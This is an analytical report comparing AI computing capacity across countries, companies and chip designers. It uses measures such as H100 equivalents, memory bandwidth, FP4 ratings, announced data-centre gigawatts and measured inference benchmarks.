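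The inefficiency of China's chips has a much smaller effect. In the sales table, Chinese buyers account for 13% of the TDP of the world's AI chips but 7% of H100e. If AI used a tenth of data-centre electricity, that six-point difference would add only 0.6 percentage points to China's share of the total. Almost all of the narrowing comes from the electricity used by ordinary websites, storage and business software.

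A count of buildings has the same weakness. Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds* cites the insurer Allianz Trade's figure of 5,427 operating data centres in the United States, 45% of the world's total. Few of them are AI data centres, and the count does not measure their size.

### How secure are first and second place?

The next table compares the ratios. "Europe" means the European Union in the cluster rows and the whole region in the others.

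| Measure | Date | US ÷ China | China ÷ Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI clusters, H100e | March 2025 | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| AI clusters, 16-bit | March 2025 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| AI chips by destination, H100e | since 2022 | 7.2 | – |
| TOP500, number of systems | June 2026 | 5.4 | 0.2 |
| Data-centre electricity | 2024 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

The United States ranks first in every row, and no plausible error in the AI data would change that. Its lead is smallest in electricity use, but China's data centres would still have to consume 80% more to catch up.

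China's second place is less certain if the European Union counts as one country. If Pilz and colleagues found 20% of China's computing power but only 10% of the EU's, China's true total would be 550,000 H100e and the EU's would be 500,000. For public systems, they are more likely to have found a larger share of the EU's computing power than of China's, because governments publish more about their machines than companies do, and public machines are prominent in Europe. The import data also make a tie unlikely, because they leave about 18% of the world's AI computing power for all countries other than the United States and China, and Europe would need more than half of that to match China's 10%.

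No single European country comes close to China in AI chips. Germany and Japan rank above China only by number of TOP500 systems, which is the least relevant of these measures.

### Where chips stand and who owns them

American firms own more of the world's AI computing power than the United States hosts. The five hyperscalers owned 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. CoreWeave and xAI add about 1.4 million H100e, or 7%, for a total of 78%. The United States hosts 72%. The two datasets cover different periods, so the gap of six percentage points is rough. It would amount to about 1.2 million H100e, as much as China holds in Huawei chips and officially sold Nvidia chips.

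Countries also rank differently by company headquarters than by production site elsewhere in the AI industry. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divided the AI supply chain into 137 elements and recorded which countries had a position in each. Switzerland has nine positions when counted by company headquarters but only one when counted by production site. Vietnam has one by headquarters and four by production site. They point out that having a headquarters or a factory in the country is not enough to give a government control.

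Malaysia ranks far higher as a host than as an owner. It was on track to become the world's third-largest data-centre country by 2026, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*. Oracle owns the Johor cluster and ByteDance uses it, so it counts towards Malaysia only by location, towards the United States by owner and towards China by user.

Even Malaysia's total by location is uncertain, because some chips are re-exported. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference was all spent on H100 servers, each priced at 1.64 times the chips inside, it would have bought about 78,000 H100s. That is 0.4% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, which is too little to affect the American or Chinese rank but could move a middle-ranked country several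 places.

### The Gulf states and announced gigawatts

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia rank near the top of some published lists because they count unbuilt data centres. TRG Datacenters credits the United States with 39.7 million H100e, twice the world's total at the end of 2025. *United States Anchors the Field* (2025), which repeats the ranking, gives 23 million for the UAE, also more than the world's total, and 7.2 million for Saudi Arabia.

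Most of these totals come from a few planned sites in Epoch AI's cluster data. The table lists the largest planned sites in the Gulf and some in other middle-ranked countries. The last column divides H100e by megawatts.

| Planned site | Power | H100e | Assumed year | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US campus, Abu Dhabi | 5,000 MW | 20M | 2030 | 4,000 |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | 1,000 MW | 2.5M | 2029 | 2,500 |
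| DataVolt, Saudi Arabia | 1,500 MW | 5.1M | 2031 | 3,400 |
| HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia | 500 MW | 1.5M | 2030 | 3,000 |
| South Korea | 3,000 MW | 5.1M | 2028 | 1,700 |
| Fluidstack, France | 1,000 MW | 1.3M | 2028 | 1,300 |
| Reliance, India | 1,000 MW | 1.1M | 2027 | 1,100 |

The first two rows add up to 22.5 million H100e, almost all of the UAE's 23 million. But Stargate UAE is part of the larger campus, so adding the two counts the same gigawatt twice. Saudi Arabia's 7.2 million also counts DataVolt's first 300 megawatts twice, once as a separate entry and once within the full site.

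Epoch AI calls its computing figures for the Gulf sites and the South Korean one very rough estimates based on announced power and completion year. It assumes that sites completed later will have more efficient chips, and so more H100e per megawatt. This assumption reverses the ranking of South Korea and Saudi Arabia. South Korea's single site has 3,000 MW, while the two Saudi sites have 2,000 MW together. Saudi Arabia leads in H100e, by 6.6 million to 5.1 million, only because Epoch AI expects the Saudi sites to open two or three years later. A delay to the South Korean project would therefore raise South Korea's estimated total.

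The ranking also depends on which list of announcements is used. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists projects of at least a gigawatt totaling 5 GW each for the UAE and India, 4 GW for South Korea, 3.6 GW for Canada and 3.5 GW for Saudi Arabia. India ties for first in that list, although its Reliance site is the smallest in the table above when measured in H100e.

Ranking by ownership could put Saudi Arabia ahead of the UAE. By location, the UAE leads with 5 GW of announced capacity to Saudi Arabia's 2 GW in Epoch AI's data. But Epoch AI lists no owner for the Abu Dhabi campus as a whole. The Emirati firm G42 is to build the campus and operate it with several American companies, and Epoch AI lists OpenAI's Stargate project as the owner of 1 GW. The Saudi capacity belongs to two Saudi companies, DataVolt and HUMAIN. If G42 ends up owning less than 2 GW of the campus, Saudi firms will own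 more announced capacity than Emirati ones.

Neither country has a definite rank by the chips its companies own today, because Epoch AI's ownership data group those companies in an "Other" category with smaller cloud companies and governments around the world.

### Sovereign AI and the middle-ranked countries

Nvidia's accounts give some idea of how much the middle-ranked countries buy for themselves. About 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025 came from what it calls "sovereign AI", meaning national computing projects by governments and local companies working with them. In the 2025 sales data used earlier, 9% of Nvidia's sales came to about $9.9 billion and 0.6 million H100e, so 15% would be about $16.5 billion and 1 million H100e, slightly less than Meta bought from all its suppliers that year.

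That million is also small compared with what these countries host. If 18% of the world's computing power is outside the United States and China, they hosted about 3.6 million H100e at the end of 2025. Sovereign buyers also bought chips in earlier years, but probably far fewer, because the market was smaller. Much of the computing power in middle-ranked countries therefore probably belongs to American cloud companies or to private firms outside Nvidia's sovereign category.

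Sovereign revenue can't be used to rank countries, since Nvidia's 15% figure covers all of them together. A single large order can move a country several places. HUMAIN's first planned phase has 18,000 of Nvidia's B300-generation chips, or about 46,000 H100e. That is almost as much as Pilz and colleagues found in the EU in March 2025, though their list covered only a fraction of the computing power there.

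Within Europe, the leader changes with the measure. Germany has the most systems on the TOP500, but Europe 2031 finds that AI computing power is currently concentrated in the Nordic countries. It forecasts that by 2031 France will have 37% of the European total, and Norway and Germany 9% each, assuming most announced projects go ahead.

France's future rank will also depend on how a list counts foreign investment. The UAE is helping to pay for the 1 GW Fluidstack campus, and Epoch AI names the French developer Mistral as the user. The campus would count toward France's total in a ranking by location or user, but part of it might count toward the UAE's in a ranking by owner.

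## Number format, memory and measured speed as alternative weights

H100e rates chips by their peak speed in 8-bit, a format that stores each number in eight binary digits. Using fewer digits makes numbers less precise but lets most chips work faster. Epoch AI now uses this format, but in 2024 it compared the largest owners by 16-bit speed.

### Ratings in 16, 8 and 4 bits

Most chips, like the H100, run twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so their ratings relative to an H100 are the same in either format. Google's TPU v4 and AMD's MI250X run no faster in 8-bit, so their 16-bit ratings are about twice their 8-bit ratings. Both chips are old and there are few of them, so using 16-bit ratings would add about 1% to the total for Google's chips and less than 1% to AMD's.

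The format mattered more in 2024, because Epoch AI's estimate that Google's TPUs were equivalent to 650,000 H100s treated them all as v4s. In 8-bit, the same calculation gives about 325,000. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia had sold the equivalent of 3 million H100s by then. If Google had 8% of those and Microsoft 21%, Google leads Microsoft by 890,000 to 630,000 in 16-bit but trails with 565,000 in 8-bit. That reversal is an artefact of treating all the TPUs as v4s. Most were by then v5es, which, unlike v4s, double their speed in 8-bit.

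A 4-bit format changes the weights more. According to the manufacturers' specifications, Nvidia's B200 is twice as fast in 4-bit floating point (FP4) as in 8-bit, the B300 is three times as fast, and AMD's MI350X and MI355X are twice as fast. No other chip in the sales table has an FP4 mode. The last column below divides each chip's rating by the H100's 8-bit rate, using FP4 ratings for these four chips and 8-bit ratings for the rest.

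| Designer | 16-bit | 8-bit (H100e) | FP4 where available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 11.4M | 11.4M | 20.2M |
| Google | 3.14M | 3.10M | 3.10M |
| Amazon | 1.14M | 1.14M | 1.14M |
| AMD | 1.02M | 1.02M | 1.14M |
| Huawei | 0.73M | 0.71M | 0.71M |

FP4 ratings raise Nvidia's share from 66% to 77% and bring AMD level with Amazon, but they affect the ranking of owners more. In H100e, an 8-bit measure, Google ranks first with a secure lead of 1.5 to 1 over Microsoft. In FP4, assuming the same shares of Nvidia's and AMD's sales, the two are nearly tied, at 4.7 million for Google and 4.5 million for Microsoft. Microsoft would draw level if its share of Nvidia's sales exceeded Google's by 14 percentage points, and the estimated gap is 13.

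But a 4-bit operation is worth less than an 8-bit one. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) note in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* that models lose some quality when they run in FP4. US export controls adjust for this by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits, which gives its "total processing performance". On this measure the B200 gains nothing from FP4, and the B300 counts as 3.8 H100s instead of 2.5. Nvidia's total rises by about 10%, and no designer changes rank.

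The H20 also scores low on the export-control measure, which, like H100e, ignores memory. Epoch AI cites Bernstein figures of 5,120 for Huawei's Ascend 910B, 4,493 for Cambricon's main chip and 2,368 for the H20. Divided by the H100's figure of about 15,800, these come to 0.32, 0.28 and 0.15, close to the H100e ratings.

### Why memory limits text generation and arithmetic limits training

A language model answers a request in two phases. The first, called prefill, processes all the tokens (word fragments) of the prompt at once. The second, called decode, generates the answer one token at a time.

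A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. Processing each token requires about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in total.

- **Writing one token:** The chip has to read all 70 gigabytes from memory. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s), so this takes 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes 0.07 milliseconds, and the arithmetic units sit idle for the rest of the time.
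- **Reading a prompt of 4,000 tokens:** The chip still reads the parameters only once, but it does 4,000 times as much arithmetic. That takes 280 milliseconds, so arithmetic is now the limit.

Training resembles prefill because the chip processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the parameters. An H20 has 4.0 TB/s of memory bandwidth, slightly more than an H100, but only 15% of the H100's 8-bit speed. It would generate a token in 17.5 milliseconds, faster than the H100, but take 1.9 seconds to process the prompt.

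Operators get around the memory limit by serving many users at once, so that each reading of the parameters produces a token for every user. In this example, arithmetic would become the limit at about 295 simultaneous users on an H100, 37 on an H20 and about 560 on a TPU v6e. But the chip must still read each user's stored context separately, and larger groups make everyone wait longer. In one configuration in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026), raising the speed for each user from 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each chip's total output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second.

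Chips also fall short of their rated bandwidth. SemiAnalysis puts the combined bandwidth of eight B200s at 64 TB/s, and the model GLM-5 must read about 42 GB from memory per token in 8-bit format, so a single user could get at most about 1,500 tokens per second. The fastest measured result was 494, about a third of that, because starting and synchronising each step takes time.

### The sales table weighted by bandwidth

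The next table compares each chip's bandwidth with its H100e rating. The figures for the H200, B200 and TPU v7 match those in SemiAnalysis and in The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two*. The other figures are the makers' specifications, except those for the Ascend chips, which are the ones most often quoted.

| Chip | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Bandwidth relative to H100 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
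| A100 | 2.0 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| H100 | 3.35 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| H200 | 4.8 | 1.43 | 1.00 |
| H20 | 4.0 | 1.19 | 0.15 |
| B200, B300 | 8.0 | 2.39 | 2.53 |
| TPU v5e | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| TPU v6e | 1.64 | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| TPU v7 | 7.37 | 2.20 | 2.33 |
| Trainium2 | 2.9 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| MI300X | 5.3 | 1.58 | 1.32 |
| Ascend 910B | 1.6 | 0.48 | 0.34–0.35 |
| Ascend 910C | 3.2 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

The H20 gains most, by a factor of eight. The TPU v6e loses most, and it supplies two-thirds of the H100e of Google's TPUs. Multiplying these bandwidths by the number of chips in Epoch AI's sales table gives totals in exabytes (millions of terabytes) per second:

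| Designer | Bandwidth (EB/s) | Share of bandwidth | Share of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 43.1 | 68% | 66% |
| Google | 8.4 | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 4.9 | 8% | 6.5% |
| AMD | 4.3 | 7% | 5.9% |
| Huawei | 3.0 | 5% | 4.1% |

The order of the chip designers stays the same. The gap between Amazon and AMD is again too small to rank them reliably, since AMD would be ahead if both companies' data ended in September 2025. The sales table doesn't separate H200s from H100s, so Nvidia's total counts them all as H100s. The total would be 7% higher if all the Hoppers sold outside China since mid-2024 were H200s.

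The four largest owners also keep their order. With the same shares of Nvidia's and AMD's sales as before, Google has 11.3 EB/s, Microsoft 8.7, Amazon 7.8 and Meta 5.8. Google's lead over Microsoft falls to 1.3 to 1. The two would be level if Google's share of Nvidia's sales were 5% and Microsoft's 25%, the extreme case in which Google still led clearly in H100e.

China's position changes far more. Its officially bought Nvidia chips and its Ascends have 10.0 EB/s of memory bandwidth, or 16% of the world's total, the same as its share of chips and more than twice its share of H100e. Microsoft's Nvidia chips provide twice as much computing power as China's AI chips but only 7.7 EB/s, about three-quarters of China's bandwidth. China's lead could be much smaller, because adding Microsoft's AMD chips and assuming it has as many H200s as possible raises Microsoft's total to 9.4 EB/s.

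Inside China, switching from H100e to bandwidth reverses the order of the two main suppliers. Huawei leads Nvidia's official sales by 61% in H100e, but Nvidia has 2.3 times Huawei's bandwidth. Nvidia's H20s alone have twice the bandwidth of all Huawei's Ascends. To match Nvidia's bandwidth, Huawei would have had to make more than twice as many chips as Epoch AI estimates.

Ranking by memory capacity, which limits the size of model and the number of users a chip can serve, further narrows the gaps among the companies ranked below Nvidia. Based on the makers' specifications, Google's chips hold about 197 petabytes in total, Amazon's 166, AMD's 152 and Huawei's 122.

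### What an H20 is worth for inference

ChinaTalk claims that the H20 can outperform an H100 at inference. This is true for decode but not for prefill, so the H20's value depends on how much of each a workload involves.

Suppose that an H100 spends a share *f* of its time on decode, limited by bandwidth, and the rest on prefill, limited by arithmetic. An H20 doing the same work is then worth:

1 ÷ [(1 − *f*) ÷ 0.15 + *f* ÷ 1.19] H100s

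The table applies the same method to every officially sold Nvidia chip and every Ascend in China.

| Share of an H100's time on decode | One H20, in H100s | Nvidia in China | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.15 | 0.44M | 0.71M |
| 50% | 0.27 | 0.65M | 0.80M |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.84M | 0.84M |
| 90% | 0.70 | 1.34M | 0.88M |
| 100% | 1.19 | 2.09M | 0.91M |

An H20 outperforms an H100 only if decode takes more than 97% of the H100's time. But China has so many H20s that Nvidia's chips there, combined, overtake Huawei's once that share passes about 70%.

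Real workloads fall on both sides of that point. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, measured an Ascend 910C reading 6,688 tokens per second and writing 1,943. At those speeds, decode would take 46% of the chip time for a request with a 4,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer, and 93% if those lengths were reversed, as when a model reasons at length. Agents that write code have long prompts, with a median of 140,000 tokens in SemiAnalysis's new test, but they can reuse up to about 99% of the stored context from earlier steps.

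Operators can also run prefill on one group of chips and decode on another. A company with enough Ascends or H800s for prefill could use its H20s only for decode, where each is worth slightly more than an H100. The H20's value therefore depends partly on which other chips its owner has.

### Measured speeds of Nvidia, AMD and Google chips

Benchmarks test how closely chips' actual performance matches their ratings. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *InferenceX v2*, ran language models on nearly 1,000 Nvidia and AMD chips. AMD's MI355X and Nvidia's B200 have almost the same 8-bit rating, and they performed about equally on the model DeepSeek-R1 in 8-bit with comparable open-source software. The B200 performed better when it ran Nvidia's own software. In FP4, with prefill and decode on separate chips, the MI355X fell well behind because AMD's software handled the combination badly. SemiAnalysis'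 *Agentic Inference Costs* finds that the gap persisted on newer work, with an agent workload in FP4 costing 48% more on the MI355X than on the B200 at July 2026 prices.

In an earlier comparison by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025), H100s and H200s usually answered faster when handling few simultaneous requests, while AMD's MI300X had the higher peak output when handling many.

The links between chips can affect inference speed more than the chips themselves. The GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 B200-generation chips joined by fast links, and each chip is rated only about 10% higher than a standalone B200. Yet Patel and colleagues found that each chip in the rack produced almost three times as many tokens as a standalone B200 when every user received 60 tokens per second. At 130 tokens per second per user, the advantage almost disappeared. Owners who bought Blackwell chips in these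 racks may therefore have far more inference capacity than their H100e totals suggest.

H100e also gives the B200 and B300 the same weight. But in results from the industry benchmark MLPerf, listed in Wccftech's *MLPerf v5.1 AI Inference Benchmark Showdown*, a rack of 72 B300-generation chips ran DeepSeek-R1 25% faster than a rack of 72 B200-generation chips.

Ibarra and colleagues published the first outside test of Google's TPU v7 on their benchmark in September 2026. They ran Qwen3.5, a 397-billion-parameter open model, in 8-bit, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. At 20 tokens per second per user, the TPU processed 9,364 tokens per second, compared with 8,903 for Nvidia's B200 and 8,925 for its B300. Relative to standalone chip ratings, the TPU did about 4% better than the B200. At most other settings it was slower than Nvidia's chips, though usually cheaper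 per token.

The test suited the TPU in some ways. Google's engineers had tuned the software for this model, and the comparison excluded FP4, the format in which Nvidia keeps its lead. TPUs also lose speed on models whose dimensions don't fit the hardware. The v6e and v7 multiply numbers in blocks 256 wide, and Ibarra and colleagues calculate that Llama 3 8B can use at most half of that capacity in its attention layers, which are 128 wide. For OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose attention layers are 64 wide, the limit is a quarter. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* gives the same example and advises customers to look at effective speed.

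Trainium is harder to judge. Patel and colleagues planned to add Trainium3 to their benchmark later in 2026, but the Amazon chips in the sales table are Trainium2s and older.

### Huawei's results and independent evidence

Huawei's best published results come from the CloudMatrix384, which links 384 Ascend 910C chips. Zuo and colleagues, who work at Huawei and the cloud company SiliconFlow, ran DeepSeek-R1 on it at 8-bit precision. They report 4.45 tokens per second in prefill and 1.29 in decode for each trillion operations per second of rated capacity. Both figures are higher than published results for the H100 and H800.

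Those ratios also help to check the 910C's H100e rating. Dividing 6,688 tokens per second by 4.45 implies an 8-bit rating of about 1,500 trillion operations per second, or 0.76 H100e. Epoch AI's figure is 0.77, so Huawei's own accounting supports the assumption that the chip doubles its speed in 8-bit.

DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion parameters per token, which requires about 74 billion operations. The 910C thus achieved about 33% of its rated speed in prefill and 10% in decode. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports 2.49 million tokens per second on the same model from 288 B300-generation chips, which is about 13% of their 8-bit rating or 4% of their FP4 rating. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but inference ran far below peak speed in both.

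The decode result was 1,943 tokens per second with a limit of 50 milliseconds per token. With a limit of 15 milliseconds, it fell to 538. Two months later, *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) reported 2,400 tokens per second at the 50-millisecond limit, with somewhat shorter texts.

A manufacturer's engineers got these results on a model they had tuned for, so other users may get worse results. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Ascend chips, reports that vLLM, a popular program for running models, needs a separate Ascend version that rewrites large parts of the original and supports only some of its features. ChinaTalk considers it an open question whether Chinese chips deliver their promised performance.

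### The argument over rated speed

Epoch AI calls operations per second the single most useful metric, because an AI chip's basic purpose is to perform operations, but it also calls the metric an imperfect proxy. It considers H100e most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit. ChinaTalk objects that H100e undervalues the H20, but uses it for lack of a better unit.

A rating's main advantage is that it stays fixed. Patel and colleagues found that AMD's software nearly doubled the output of the same chips on DeepSeek-R1 in under two months. A ranking by measured speed could change that quickly without anyone buying a chip, and it would also depend on the model and the speed promised to each user. Results also depend on who tunes the software. Artificial Analysis warns that the MI355X and H200 may have more room for improvement in its agent benchmark, because its own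 staff set them up while vendors tuned other systems.

But the critics are right that H100e is a poor measure of inference capacity. The bandwidth totals above are a better measure for owners who mainly use their chips to generate text, and they are just as stable because they also come from specifications. Neither unit accounts for weak software, which is easier to handle by applying a discount to the totals.

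### How large a discount would change a rank

A chip's discount is the percentage by which its useful speed per rated operation falls short of its rival's. If both chips reach 30% of their peak, the discount is zero. The break-even discount, at which two holders would tie, is the leader's margin divided by the capacity of its discounted chips, both measured in H100e. Google leads Microsoft by 1.40 million H100e and has 3.10 million in TPUs, so the break-even discount on TPUs is 45%.

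| Discounted chips | Ranking in H100e | Break-even discount |
|---|---|---|
| TPUs | Google ahead of Microsoft, as owners | 45% |
| TPUs | Google ahead of Amazon, as designers | 63% |
| Amazon's own chips | Amazon ahead of Meta, as owners | 32% |
| AMD chips | AMD ahead of Huawei, as designers | 30% |
| Ascends | Huawei ahead of Nvidia's official sales in China | 38% |

The TPU v7 results suggest no discount at high load, but v7s made up only 6% of the TPUs' computing power in the sales table. For the v6e, Aigazine's *NVIDIA widens 5x cost advantage* reports second-hand that Artificial Analysis found that running Llama 3.3 70B cost $5.13 per million tokens, compared with $1.06 on the H100. If the two chips rented for similar prices, the v6e was about a fifth as fast as an H100, which is 78% below its rating. Applying that discount to every v6e would cut Google's total to about 2.4 million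 H100e, below Microsoft's 2.6 million.

Google's own workloads probably run much better on TPUs than the tested model did. Google designs its models and chips together, whereas the test used an outside model and software that Google has since been replacing. Discounting TPUs by 45% is plausible for cloud customers whose models suit the chips poorly, but much less so for Google as a whole.

Huawei's lead over Nvidia in China is easier to overturn. Huawei's published results imply that its chips' rated computing power needs no discount relative to the H100's, but a customer without Huawei's engineers could plausibly lose 38% of it. For training, a discount above 38% would put Nvidia ahead only if its customers could use their H20s as efficiently as their faster chips, because H20s supply half of Nvidia's computing power in China, measured in H100 equivalents.
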